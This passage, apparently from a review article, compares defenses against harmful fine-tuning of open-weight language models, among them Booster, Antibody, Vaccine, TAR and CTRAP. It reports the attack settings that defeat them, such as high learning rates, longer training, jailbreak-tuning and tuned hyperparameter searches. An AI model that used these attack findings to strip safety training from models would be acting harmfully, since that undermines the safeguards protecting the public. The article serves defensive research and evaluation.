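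Another of their attacks, this one with a control, ran for 100 epochs on 700 examples built around AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. Booster scored 36.9 and the control 39.5. Huang and colleagues had reported almost the same result in *Booster* (36.7 against 40.7), so two teams have now found that Booster makes little difference after 100 epochs on this kind of data. The newer figures come from a single run. Antibody scored 24.2 in that run, so its resistance to long training doesn't extend to every task.

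Against the shorter attack at 1e-5, Booster's advantage held up in another team's hands. These are mean harmful scores over three tasks (sentiment, news classification and mathematics), with a fifth of the data harmful:

| Model | HS, control (%) | HS, Vaccine (%) | HS, Booster (%) | HS, Antibody (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 31.6 | 35.8 | 13.1 | 1.3 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 26.5 | 25.5 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
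| Gemma-2-9B | 37.6 | 47.2 | 23.3 | 4.7 |

Vaccine did worse than the control on two of the three models. This may be partly because Huang and colleagues had tuned its strength setting for their own comparison.

Booster weakened quickly with more attack data, its score rising from 9.1 to 31.8 when the GSM8K attack grew from 1,000 examples to 1,500. The extra harmful examples probably explain only part of this increase. With 1,000 examples and a harmful ratio of 0.25, which gives 5,000 exposures to harmful examples, Booster scored only 13.5. The 1,500-example attack had 6,000 exposures, a fifth more, but about 50% more weight updates.

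The 2024 results in *Booster* allow a cleaner comparison between two attacks that used the same 200 harmful examples. The attack with 1,000 more benign examples had twice as many updates, and it left Booster's score 8 points higher and the control's 12 points higher than the other attack did. Benign examples seem to help the attack, perhaps because every update moves the weights further from their values after safety training.

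### What Antibody changes in safety training

Antibody adds two terms to the ordinary safety loss. The first is nearly the same as Booster's penalty. Nguyen and colleagues define the sharpness of the harmful loss as its value at the current weights minus the lowest value within a small distance. In practice they estimate that lowest value with Booster's simulated step. The difference lies in how heavily the penalty counts. Booster multiplies it by a constant, 5 by default, while Antibody recalculates the multiplier at every step. With the team's settings, the formula reduces to

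λ = max(0, 5 − (s · a) / ‖s‖²)

where s is the gradient of the sharpness and a is the gradient of the safety loss. If the safety update would already flatten the harmful loss, s · a is positive and the multiplier falls below 5. If the safety update would make the harmful loss steeper, the multiplier rises above 5. When the two gradients are unrelated, Antibody's first term is the same as Booster's.

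Antibody's second term protects refusals, which Booster's penalty does not. Like Booster, Antibody simulates only one harmful step. It then trains the model to give a generic refusal, such as "I cannot fulfill your request", at the weights that step produces.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the refusal term on its own by adding it to Booster, with ordinary fine-tuning afterwards:

| GSM8K examples, p = 0.2 | Harmful exposures | HS, Booster (%) | HS, Booster with refusal term (%) |
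|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2,000 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| 1,500 | 6,000 | 31.8 | 28.9 |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 39.5 | 41.8 |
| 2,500 | 10,000 | 44.5 | 48.5 |

The term helped against mid-sized attacks, but the model did slightly worse with it against the two largest. Nguyen and colleagues say they meant it mainly to support what Antibody does during fine-tuning, not to work alone.

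### Reweighting the user's examples

During fine-tuning, Antibody estimates which of the user's examples are harmful by asking how the model itself would respond. For each example it computes

score = log [P(answer in the data) / P(generic refusal)]

A model that still refuses harmful requests assigns a higher probability to the refusal than to a harmful answer, so harmful examples get low scores. Antibody applies the softmax function to the scores in each batch, which produces weights that add up to 1, each proportional to the exponential of its score. In a hypothetical batch of one benign example with a score of 2 and one harmful example with a score of −3, the weights would be 0.993 and 0.007, so the harmful example would hardly affect the update.

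The default attack on GSM8K shows what each part contributes. Lisa, which also acts during fine-tuning, provides a useful comparison.

| Defense | HS (%) | FA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9 | 10.9 |
| Antibody's flatness term | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| Flatness term and reweighting | 4.4 | 13.8 |
| Flatness term, reweighting and refusal term | 1.2 | 15.1 |
| Booster | 9.1 | 16.3 |
| Lisa | 5.9 | 9.2 |
| Booster, then Lisa | 1.3 | 12.2 |

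Safety training accounts for a good part of the reduction. Booster followed by Lisa did about as well as the full Antibody method, so a provider can get most of the remaining benefit from a different intervention during fine-tuning. On Gemma-2-9B, the combination had a lower mean score than Antibody over the three tasks, 2.7 against 4.7.

The flatness term's score of 13.0 is odd because the method should be almost the same as Booster with the adaptive multiplier, yet it did worse here than Booster with a constant one. Nguyen and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that the adaptive multiplier consistently improved Booster, for example from 15.9 to 9.0 on news classification. The evidence that Antibody's safety training improves on Booster's is therefore mixed.

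A company that sells fine-tuning can apply the reweighting to every customer's job. Someone who has downloaded the weights will use an ordinary trainer, which leaves only the protection from safety training. The tests with more epochs and higher learning rates used the full method, including reweighting, so they are weak evidence of how an open-weight model with Antibody's safety training would hold up. In the data-size test, which had no reweighting, Booster with the refusal term gave unsafe answers to almost half the prompts once the fine-tuning data reached 2,500 examples.

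The reweighting may also explain why Antibody fails at high learning rates. Reweighting works only while the model still prefers refusals. If a few large updates reverse that preference, harmful examples get larger weights, and the next updates push the model further in the same direction. Nguyen and colleagues say they added the refusal term because of this kind of drift, and list large learning rates among Antibody's limitations. They did not test whether the drift causes the failure at 1e-4.

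Antibody's safety training took 5.8 hours, compared with 5.1 for Booster and 1.0 for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Its reweighting lengthened each customer's job from 0.26 to 0.46 hours.

### Targeted Vaccine and vulnerability-aware alignment

Vaccine applies its disturbances at every layer of the model. *Targeted Vaccine* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that disturbing fewer layers worked better. Disturbing about the first 20 of Llama2-7B's 32 layers gave a harmful score of 14.6 after an attack, compared with 23.8 for all 32. Their method, T-Vaccine, uses the length of the gradient at each layer to measure how strongly the loss on a batch of harmful examples depends on that layer. At each training step, it picks eight layers at random, favoring those with longer gradients, and disturbs and trains only those eight. Freezing the rest cuts memory use from 34.3 GB to 23.5 GB, which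 fits on a high-end consumer graphics card.

Tiansheng Huang, who had led the August 2024 sweep, was one of the co-authors. Even so, the main experiments kept to a learning rate of 1e-5, 20 epochs and the AdamW optimizer. The setting they raised was the harmful ratio, in a dataset of 1,000 examples that otherwise came from the sentiment task:

| p | Harmful exposures | HS, control (%) | HS, RepNoise (%) | HS, TAR (%) | HS, Vaccine (%) | HS, T-Vaccine (%) |
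|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 14.4 | 13.0 | 11.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 30.9 | 26.6 | 19.2 | 23.8 | 15.0 |
| 0.2 | 4,000 | 71.9 | 50.9 | 35.7 | 45.7 | 30.3 |
| 0.4 | 8,000 | 79.2 | 63.3 | 53.7 | 59.9 | 48.3 |

T-Vaccine had the lowest score at every ratio. At the highest ratio, it still gave unsafe answers to nearly half the prompts, and its lead over TAR had shrunk to five points. The table does not show whether T-Vaccine would withstand the higher learning rates at which Vaccine failed.

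These scores are also not comparable with those in other papers, even when the attacks look identical. *Targeted Vaccine*, *Booster* and *Antibody* all attacked Llama2-7B with 1,000 GSM8K examples at p = 0.1 for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 1e-5, but their undefended controls scored 69.7, 23.2 and 15.6. The most obvious difference is that *Targeted Vaccine* used 2,000 examples for safety training and the other two used about 5,000, though batch sizes and LoRA settings also differed.

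Vulnerability-aware alignment (VAA), a method from 2025, is based on the idea that harmful fine-tuning makes a model forget some of its safety training sooner than the rest. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary, VAA identifies the safety examples vulnerable to being forgotten and gives them more weight. For instance, if an attack removed refusals about fraud long before refusals about weapons, the fraud examples would count for more. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that alignment-stage methods in general, including VAA, may not withstand many training steps or a large learning rate because the protection is fixed in advance. They did not include VAA in their tests.

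### When the attacker's data differ from the defender's

A defender has to choose harmful examples for safety training without knowing which ones an attacker will use. Most of the tests of Vaccine, RepNoise and Booster drew both the defender's and the attacker's examples from BeaverTails, and in RepNoise's case the two sets overlapped. Nguyen and colleagues built three sets with no examples in common, so Booster's good results in their default attack don't depend on having seen the attacker's exact examples. But all three sets came from the BeaverTails family, so the attacker's data still resembled the defender's.

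*Jailbreak to Protect* (Ham, Jang and colleagues, May 2026) took the provider's harmful data from a collection called LAT and the user's from a different one, BeaverTails, which also supplied the test prompts. The default attack ran for three epochs on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful and the rest from GSM8K, for a total of only 300 harmful exposures.

| Defense | HS (%) | FA (%) |
|---|---|---|
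| RepNoise | 57.2 | 37.9 |
| Vaccine | 60.9 | 27.4 |
| Booster | 58.1 | 40.0 |
| Buffer-and-Reinforce | 8.4 | 77.5 |

Ham and colleagues conclude that alignment-stage methods easily overfit to the provider's harmful data and protect poorly against other kinds. They are promoting a competing method, Buffer-and-Reinforce (last row). It attaches a removable module that already makes the model answer harmful requests, so the model has little left to learn from the user's harmful examples. After fine-tuning, the provider removes the module and adds one that strengthens refusals. Like Antibody's reweighting, this requires the provider to control the fine-tuning.

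All three older methods scored poorly, but the comparison can't establish why. It has no undefended control and no run in which the provider's and the user's harmful data came from the same source. The rival method also seems to have started from a better model. Its figures match those for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, which already had Meta's safety training and solved 62.8% of the mathematics problems before any fine-tuning. The older methods apparently started from LLaMA3-8B without that training. This difference could account for much of the accuracy gap and perhaps some of the safety gap.

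Overfitting also does not easily explain Vaccine's result, because Vaccine uses no harmful answers but had the highest harmful score of the three. It could still have overfitted to the kinds of request in LAT. Matching the attacker's data did not help Buffer-and-Reinforce either. Its harmful score was 13.5 when Ham and colleagues prepared it with BeaverTails, the attacker's source, and 8.4 when they used LAT. They attribute the difference to BeaverTails producing a weaker temporary jailbreak. Overfitting is more plausible for RepNoise, whose developers had warned of it.

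In a narrower check of Antibody, Nguyen and colleagues mixed in the 100 harmful examples used in the 2023 attack by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, which came from outside BeaverTails. Harmful examples tended to receive lower weights than benign ones before fine-tuning, and the gap was wider afterwards, so the reweighting could still distinguish unfamiliar harmful data from benign data. The check measured only these weights, not the finished model's harmful score, and it does not show how much protection safety training alone provides.

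### Vaccine and Booster in one training step

Vaccine disturbs representations and Booster simulates a change of weights, so the two might protect against different effects of an attack. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (September 2026), Akram, Yenugu and colleagues combined them in a method called VaccineBooster. Each training step computes a safety gradient with Vaccine's disturbances applied, then adds the gradient of Booster's penalty.

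The attack fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 500 examples, all harmful, for one epoch at a learning rate of 2e-5. This was an eighth as many exposures as in *Antibody*'s default attack, but at twice the learning rate. Before the attack, all the models refused every test prompt.

| Defense | Refusals after attack (%) | OpenAI moderation score (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine only | 30 | 0.411 |
| Booster only | 50 | 0.401 |
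| VaccineBooster | 20 | 0.315 |
| VaccineBooster, second run | 40 | 0.329 |

VaccineBooster, the combination, produced the safest text by the moderation score, but Booster alone refused more prompts, five out of ten against two. Akram and colleagues suggest that Vaccine's part mainly affects what the model writes and Booster's part mainly affects whether it refuses. They call this an observed pattern because the test used only ten prompts. The difference in refusals is weak evidence, because a gap at least that large would appear about a third of the time if the two models were equally likely to refuse. The second run of VaccineBooster, with identical settings, refused twice as many prompts as the first.

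Akram and colleagues did not test an undefended control, and their Booster settings make this omission more serious. They multiplied Booster's term by 0.001, whereas the default in *Booster* is 5, five thousand times as large. At 0.001, the term may have had almost no effect. The "Booster only" model, which refused most often after the attack, would then be close to undefended and the least immunized of the models tested. They tried larger multipliers in the combined method, but the largest, 0.1, is only a fiftieth of Booster's default.

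## 2026: tuned attacks and training continued for three epochs

Most testers of Booster and its successors picked their attack settings in advance, so a defense could look strong because the attack ended early or the learning rate happened to suit it. In 2026, two teams tried to correct for this. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench, a benchmark in which a program searches for the most damaging settings against each model. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, kept the settings fixed and continued the attack for three passes through 9,000 harmful examples. Neither team found a defense that reliably kept a model both safe and useful.

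### Forty tries per attack

The search runs on Optuna, a program that uses the results of earlier trials to guess which settings to try next. Each of the 40 trials attacks a fresh copy of the model, scores its answers to harmful requests with StrongREJECT, and tests its general ability on MMLU-Pro. In the revised version of the paper, the program can vary these settings:

| Setting | Values in the search |
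|---|---|
| Learning rate | Anything from 1e-6 to 1e-3 |
| Steps | 16, 64, 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 |
| Schedule | Constant rate or cosine decay |
| Prompt format | Three chat templates |
| LoRA rank (the size of the added matrices) | 8, 16, 32 or 64 |

Every run uses AdamW with a batch size of 16, and every dataset has 1,350 examples. At that batch size, the longest run on purely harmful data would give 16,384 harmful exposures. The range of learning rates includes the high ones that defeated Vaccine and RepNoise and the unusually low one, 2e-6, that defeated TAR.

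Optuna maximizes only the StrongREJECT score. Hossain and colleagues apply the 10% limit on lost MMLU-Pro accuracy afterwards, discarding every trial that exceeded it and reporting the most harmful of the rest. Some of the 40 trials are bound to use settings that wreck the model, so an attacker who optimized for both harmfulness and capability might beat the published scores.

The capability check is also imprecise. It used 140 questions in the February version of the paper, so the sampling error for a model with 44% accuracy is about eight points either way, nearly twice the 4.4-point drop the check allows. Asking the same questions before and after the attack reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

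The benchmark covers nine attacks and 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, mostly from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Four attacks are plain fine-tuning on harmless text or harmful examples, using LoRA or updating all the weights. A fifth uses harmful examples in French. Three more are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which wraps every harmful training example in the same framing, such as a claim that the request is educational, so that the model learns to comply whenever a request uses that framing. The last attack changes the numerical representation of the prompt instead of the weights. It takes seven to eight times as much compute to run, so the team didn't tune it.

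Jailbreak-tuning was usually the most damaging attack. In the February tests it needed only 100 harmful examples among 5,000, a harmful ratio of 0.02, which is lower than in any attack on Vaccine or Booster that included harmful data. Harmful LoRA training took less compute than training all the weights and did at least as much damage in 14 of the 21 models.

Even the attacks with harmless text raised the Llama-3-8B models' scores to averages between 0.41 and 0.62. These are the worst results from a deliberate search, so they show what an attacker could achieve with harmless text but probably overstate what an ordinary customer would see after training once with sensible settings.

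### Triplet's lead disappears

Five of the 21 models were immunized versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with weights released by the methods' developers. One used TAR, and the other four used methods that act on the model's internal representations. LAT disturbs these representations during training, and ReFAT trains the model under a simulated attack that removes the representations responsible for refusals. Circuit breaking disrupts the representations that lead to harmful answers. Triplet extends circuit breaking by drawing the representations of different harmful prompts together, which makes it hard for the model to answer any of them in detail.

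Each of the 21 models, immunized or not, had at least one attack that took its StrongREJECT score above 0.68 within the capability limit. Two of the five defenses still made a clear difference in the February tests:

| Model | Mean score, malicious attacks | Worst score | MMLU-Pro before attack (%) | Refusals after malicious attacks (%) | Same, revised tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.77 | 0.88 | 44 | 15 | 10 |
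| Triplet | 0.52 | 0.87 | 44 | 38 | about 9 to 13 |
| TAR | 0.56 | 0.67 | 16 | 32 | 38 |

The mean scores come from a small judge model and the worst scores from GPT-4o-mini, though the means from both judges were the same for Triplet and the undefended model. TAR's worst score is uncertain because it is inferred from a stated difference of 0.21, while the paper also reports that every model with more than a billion parameters exceeded 0.77.

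In February, Hossain and colleagues called Triplet the leading defense because it cut the mean score by about a third without measurably reducing the model's accuracy. But its worst score was practically the same as the undefended model's. An attacker who picked one method at random would often have done badly against Triplet, but one who spent the time to try them all would have done about as well as against the undefended model. Triplet's score also rose sharply when the team relaxed the capability limit from 10% to 20%.

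In the revised version of the paper, the harmful LoRA attack and jailbreak-tuning each used 1,350 examples, all harmful. In February, they had used 64 and 100 examples, respectively. After the larger attacks, models defended with Triplet, LAT, ReFAT or circuit breaking refused no more often than the undefended model. Triplet's extra refusals in February evidently depended on the attacks using little harmful data.

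Only TAR still refused more often, so it held up best on this measure, but it refused fewer than 40% of the requests. TAR had also lost most of its capability before any attack. Its MMLU-Pro accuracy was 16%, partly because 22% of its answers gave no answer letter. When a language model graded the answers and accepted ones given in words, TAR's accuracy rose to 24%, compared with at least 40% for each of the other four defenses.

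### Booster against a weak attack and a strong one

Booster is the clearest example of how much stronger a fixed setting can make a defense look. Hossain and colleagues wrote their own versions of seven methods, including Booster, and first checked whether each one worked. They found no benefit from RSN-Tune, a defense against benign fine-tuning, even when they ran its original code. Booster cut Llama-2-7B's score after one LoRA attack sixfold, from 0.18 to 0.03. But that attack was mild, since the worst attacks raise the scores of undefended models of about this size above 0.85.

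The team then tuned the defense itself. On Qwen3-8B, they ran 30 trials of Booster with different settings, including λ from 1 to 20 and α from 0.01 to 0.5, and judged each by how well it resisted a weakened attack. Tuned this way, Booster kept the StrongREJECT score down to 0.07 against that attack, which on its own would suggest a nearly complete solution. Under the strong attack, however, every configuration scored at least 0.82, which suggests that Booster gave almost no protection.

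Zloczower and colleagues respond to the objection that the defender can tune too. They argue that the defender has to choose and release one set of weights first, and the attacker can then study those weights and tailor the training to them.

The checks on the seven methods also cast doubt on an earlier comparison between Targeted Vaccine (T-Vaccine) and TAR. The code published with T-Vaccine contains a version of TAR whose simulated attack takes one step with SGD, while the original takes 64 steps with AdamW. The TAR scores that Liu and colleagues reported are therefore probably for a much simpler defense. Hossain and colleagues re-created the original and tested it against the five refusal attacks in the TAR paper. Its average score was 0.717, only slightly better than the 0.760 for no defense.

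The pattern extends beyond Booster and language models. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, which deals mostly with image models, changed one part of the attack at a time and found that protection often weakened sharply when the real attack differed from the simulated one.

### Six defenses, 27,000 exposures

Zloczower and colleagues designed their experiment to isolate the effect of training length, which TamperBench can't do because it varies length along with everything else. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA on 9,000 harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails, in batches of eight, for three epochs. This took 3,375 steps and exposed the model to harmful examples 27,000 times. The dataset had 90 times as many distinct harmful examples as Booster's default attack. The learning rate rose over the first 337 steps and then followed a cosine decay,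 much like the gentle schedule that had broken TAR. They repeated every run with peak learning rates of 1e-5, 3e-5 and 1e-4.

They applied six defenses to each of four chat models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. The defenses included Vaccine, Booster and vulnerability-aware alignment (VAA), which gives extra weight to the safety examples a model forgets soonest. Another, SAM-unlearning, trains the model so that harmful answers are unlikely and stay unlikely when its weights change slightly.

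The last two methods are meant to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities, so that the attacker gets a less useful model. CTRAP simulates one harmful training step and teaches the resulting model to output a fixed error token in ordinary conversation, so that later harmful training should make the model collapse. Self-degraded defense (SDD) teaches the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, in the hope that an attacker who trains this habit away will also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

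The team tested six defenses on four models at three learning rates, for a total of 72 defended runs, and added 12 undefended control runs. It saved each model at 21 points, closely spaced at first and further apart later. At each point it measured the model's mean StrongREJECT score on 1,000 held-out harmful prompts and its average accuracy on 600 questions from four general benchmarks.

In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The score rose by 0.372 on average, with individual rises between 0.022 and 0.520. Four of the 24 defended models show how differently the runs could turn out at the highest learning rate:

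| Run at 1e-4 | Harmfulness at release | Harmfulness at the end | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.013 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.028 | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | below its peak of 0.363 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | 0.069 or less | 0.069 or less | 0.425 | 0.378 |

The Vaccine run was the clearest failure of the four because the attacker's final model was both more harmful and more capable than the one the defender had released. Further training may have repaired some damage the defense had done.

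### A rise from near zero, and a tie with the control

Harmfulness rose in every run, but a rise alone is a weak test of whether a defense failed. A model usually scores close to zero right after safety training, so its score has little room to fall. The test would also count a defense as failed whether the score rose by 0.022 or by 0.520.

It is much worse for a defense if the defended model ends level with the undefended control. On Llama-3.1 at 1e-4, the six defended models, including VAA, CTRAP and SDD, ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528. With 1,000 prompts, sampling error could be as large as 0.03 for each score, so there is no sign in these results that any of the defenses still had an effect.

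For the other three models, Zloczower and colleagues rely more on the rise since release, and the average of 0.372 can't replace a comparison with the control. Vaccine's 0.393 on Llama-2 would mean the defense had failed if the control had ended at 0.40. But if the control had ended at 0.60, Vaccine would still have prevented about a third of the harm after 27,000 exposures, a respectable result for a company that sells fine-tuning.

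The 72 runs amount to fewer than 72 independent tests because they come from 24 defended models, each attacked three times with the same examples in the same order. One seed is enough to show that an attack can succeed, but the team also trained each defense with only one seed, and results from a poor copy of a defense are weak evidence about the method. The team had to adapt SAM-unlearning, which was designed to remove knowledge about biological weapons, and for Booster and CTRAP they used the last saved version of the model rather than choosing among several. The use of the authors' own code and a validation search for the other four defenses make poor copies less likely overall, but they don't rule them out in any one case.

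The attack used one dataset, from the same collection as the harmful data the defenses learned from. This mostly favors the defenses, since an attacker with different data might do better. The six defenses tested didn't include RepNoise or TAR, so the evidence against those two still comes from the earlier tests.

In most of the defended runs, harmfulness rose within the first epoch, over about the same stretch of training as in the undefended model. The second and third epochs were often unnecessary, so the experiment is a weaker test of training length than its design suggests. Booster's default attack in 2024 had 2,000 harmful exposures, and here a run passed that number at step 250. The learning rate was still rising at that point, so the early measurements can't show how little training would have been enough on a faster schedule.

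Zloczower and colleagues conclude that current defenses mostly delay harmful fine-tuning. If the defended and undefended models turned harmful over the same stretch of training, the delay must often have been short. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* presents a newer method that, by the paper's own account, "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it". The paper's theory predicts that the method's advantage over an ordinary model shrinks as the attacker takes more steps or raises the learning rate.

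### The exceptions

Across the 72 runs, VAA on Zephyr was the only combination in which the defense held from beginning to end. The defended model's harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at all 21 checkpoints for all three learning rates, although the undefended Zephyr was noticeably harmful even before the attack.

Before any attack, this model scored 0.425 for capability, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice tests with four options, on which guessing scores about 0.25, so the defense had removed more than half of the model's advantage over guessing. Some of its low harmfulness may therefore come from damage rather than resistance, and benchmarks that only compare the probabilities of answer letters don't measure how well the model still writes. The capability score's further fall to 0.378 during the attack is small enough to be sampling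 error.

VAA also failed to repeat this success elsewhere. On Llama-3.1 it ended level with the control. On Qwen3, harmfulness rose to 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while capability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, about chance level. This would be a partial success for the defense only if the attacker had to use the final, ruined model. But an attacker can save copies during training, and one from around the peak in harmfulness would be more harmful than the final model and might be more capable too.

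CTRAP on Zephyr also lost capability during the attack, as intended, but far too little to spoil the model for the attacker. Harmfulness reached 0.521, about as high as the undefended Llama-3.1 in the same experiment, while capability fell by only seven points. The defense itself had already lowered capability by nine points compared with the undefended Zephyr, so honest users would have lost more capability to the defense than the attacker lost during the attack.

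SDD may work as intended against very small attacks. When Hossain and colleagues re-created it, the model resisted fine-tuning on ten harmful examples and lost general ability after fine-tuning on 50 or 100. They first had to raise the defense's own learning rate to 40 times the published value, because the defense had little effect at that value. After the three-epoch attack on Llama-3.1 with 9,000 examples, the model trained with SDD was as harmful as the models trained with the other defenses.

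### One score for the whole attack

A test that looks only at the start and end of an attack can mislead in either direction. It misses VAA's peak on Qwen3, and it treats a model that resists for 400 steps just like one that gives way after 50. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, propose a single number for the whole run, which they call the tamper resistance integral:

TRI = ∫ safety(t) × capability(t) dt

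Here t is the number of training steps, and the attack lasts 500 steps. They estimate the integral from measurements taken every 100 steps. Their published scores are evidently averages over the run, since all lie between 0 and 1. Safety is the share of biosecurity questions in WMDP that the model gets wrong, and capability is its mean accuracy on three general benchmarks.

Suppose two models' capability stays at 0.6 while their safety falls from 0.8 to 0.3. In one, safety falls between steps 400 and 500, and the product of capability and safety averages 0.45. In the other, safety falls in the first 100 steps, and the average is 0.21. Both end with a product of 0.18, so comparing only the endpoints would miss the difference.

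Multiplying safety by capability at each step also means that a model must be safe and capable at the same time to score well. For this reason, TAR came last of the 11 models that Dahlgren and Muhamed tested, with a score of 0.145 (their text also gives 0.161). It averaged 0.917 for safety and 0.144 for capability.

TAR's average safety and capability scores are poor estimates of what the model knew. A model that guessed on WMDP's four-choice questions would get a quarter of them right and score 0.75 for safety, but TAR's 0.917 means it got only about 8% right. It was probably failing to give answers in a form that the scoring program could read, as it often did in TamperBench, and the program counted each failure as a sign of safety. The same fault would lower its capability score. TAR's last place therefore reflects a badly damaged model.

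The integral can also misrank defenses like CTRAP, which is designed to make harmful training destroy a model's general ability. If that happened, the product would fall and the defense would rank low even though it had worked. A low score can mean either that the defense damaged the model for everyone or that the attack damaged it for the attacker, and only the separate safety and capability curves distinguish the two.

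A high score doesn't necessarily mean resistance. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini had the highest score, 0.358, with no special defense. LAT on Llama 3 scored 0.321, barely above the 0.316 of the closest undefended model, Llama 3.1, which isn't a true control because it is a different base model.

If a company limits its customers to 300 steps, it matters a great deal whether a model becomes harmful at step 50 or step 400. When someone has their own copy of the weights, the most harmful checkpoint that still works is a better guide to the risk than any average over the run.

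## Why the resistance wears off

Anyone who downloads a defended model can train it for as long as they like, but the defense can't adapt after its developers release the weights. Zloczower and colleagues use this difference to explain the three-epoch results. They compared the objectives of fifteen defenses, including Vaccine, RepNoise, TAR and Booster, and concluded that each prepares the model for a limited attacker. Nothing in these defenses preserves the protection once an attack exceeds those limits.

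### Four kinds of objective

The defenses add to an ordinary safety-training loss, L_align, which is low when the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones well. Zloczower and colleagues sort these additions into four kinds. In the formulas below, θ stands for the model's weights.

Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA and SAM-unlearning train against a bounded perturbation. They look for the disturbance δ that most increases the safety loss, within a permitted set Δ, and train the model to withstand it:

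minimize the largest value of L_align(θ + δ) for δ in Δ

Depending on the method, the perturbation δ changes the weights or the internal representations. The objective keeps refusals stable for perturbations within Δ but doesn't constrain the model beyond it, and the attacker chooses how far to fine-tune. Vaccine's results fit this, since it helped against a small attack on the mathematics task but not against one with ten times as many harmful exposures.

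RepNoise tries to remove harmful information. Its objective has the form

L_align(θ) − β L_h(θ) + α R(θ)

where L_h is the loss on harmful answers and R measures how far the representations of harmful text are from random noise. This constrains the representations that the model has at release, for harmful text like the defender's, but not what later training makes of them. Huang and colleagues raised this objection in *Booster*, noting that harmful fine-tuning can still reshape the representations under some conditions. The December 2024 retest bore them out, since shuffling the attack data was enough to produce some successful runs.

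Booster, TAR, Antibody and CTRAP use a simulated attack. If θ′ stands for the weights after that attack, they minimize

L_align(θ) + λ R(θ′)

Here R is the quantity the developers want to be low at θ′. For example, Booster penalizes the fall in harmful loss, while CTRAP penalizes a model that still works normally. The objective constrains the model along the simulated fine-tuning route but not along other routes, including longer ones. TAR's biosecurity model withstood many attacks at the learning rates simulated in its training, but a schedule that approached the same rates gradually defeated it every time.

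SEAM and SDD couple harmful learning to a loss of general ability. SEAM trains two gradients to point in opposite directions: g_h, for the loss on harmful answers, and g_c, for the loss on ordinary tasks. A small step of plain gradient descent on harmful data, with learning rate η, changes the ordinary loss by about

−η(g_h · g_c)

When the gradients for harmful answers and for other tasks oppose each other, learning harmful answers makes the model worse at those other tasks. SDD aims for the same effect by training the model to give irrelevant answers to harmful requests. Both methods create this link at the released weights, but it may weaken as fine-tuning changes the weights.

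After three epochs of fine-tuning, Llama-3.1 with SDD was about as harmful as the undefended model. That alone doesn't prove that SDD failed, because the defense allows a model to become harmful as long as it also loses its ability. CTRAP has the same goal but uses a simulated attack. Its failure on Zephyr is easier to interpret because the model became harmful and kept most of its ability.

The four kinds are useful for describing what a defense leaves unprotected, but they explain less than they seem to. Any defense could count as preparing for a limited attacker, because every training procedure uses finite data and computation. A developer can't use that label to predict how long the protection will last, or to explain why VAA held on Zephyr and failed on Llama-3.1.

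Zloczower and colleagues also inferred that the attacked models had left a protected region, but they didn't measure where it ended. Most defended models became harmful about as soon as the undefended ones, so an attack must usually have crossed any such region quickly. Their explanation fits the results, but no experiment has tested it directly.

### A toy model of delay

A one-dimensional example shows how a defense can look nearly perfect in a short test and fail soon afterwards. It is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose that an attack moves the weights in a single direction, and that after a distance x the harmful loss has fallen by

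g·x + (μ/2)·x²

The number g is the slope at release, and μ sets how quickly the slope steepens as the attack proceeds. Booster's penalty is roughly proportional to the length of the harmful gradient, so a defense like Booster would be aimed at making g small.

At each step, gradient descent moves x by the learning rate η times the current slope, g + μx. The new slope is

g + μ[x + η(g + μx)] = (1 + ημ)(g + μx)

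so every step multiplies the slope by 1 + ημ. After t steps it is g(1 + ημ)ᵗ. At distance D, the slope must equal g + μD. Setting the two expressions equal and taking logarithms gives the number of steps:

t = ln(1 + μD/g) / ln(1 + ημ)

With μ = D = 1, the results are:

| Initial slope g | Learning rate η | Steps, gradient descent | Steps, normalized gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 241 | 100 |
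| 0.001 | 0.01 | 694 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 234 | 33 |

Making the initial slope, g, a hundred times smaller less than triples the length of the attack, so tripling the learning rate cancels the whole delay. Each further tenfold reduction in g adds only about 231 steps, because g appears inside a logarithm.

After 241 steps, the undefended model (g = 0.1) has gone the full distance and its harmful loss has fallen by 0.6. The defended model (g = 0.001) has covered 1% of the distance, and its loss has fallen by about 0.00006. A tester who stopped there might think it immune, but it needs only another 453 steps to get as far as the undefended model. Huang and colleagues describe Booster's aim as making harmful loss fall more slowly, which amounts to slowing the attack.

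The last column of the table shows an optimizer that divides the gradient by its length, as Adam roughly does. It moves x by exactly η at every step, however flat the loss is, so flattening the loss provides no protection.

Real attacks don't follow the formula exactly. A model has billions of weights, and the steepest directions limit how far an attacker can raise the learning rate before training breaks down. The harmful loss also can't keep falling faster and faster, as it does in the formula. Adam estimates the gradient from small batches and scales each weight's update separately, so if the harmful gradient is tiny compared with the random variation between batches, much of Adam's movement will be noise. This could be why some defenses do slow attacks that use AdamW, as T-Vaccine did when it halved the harmful score in its own tests.

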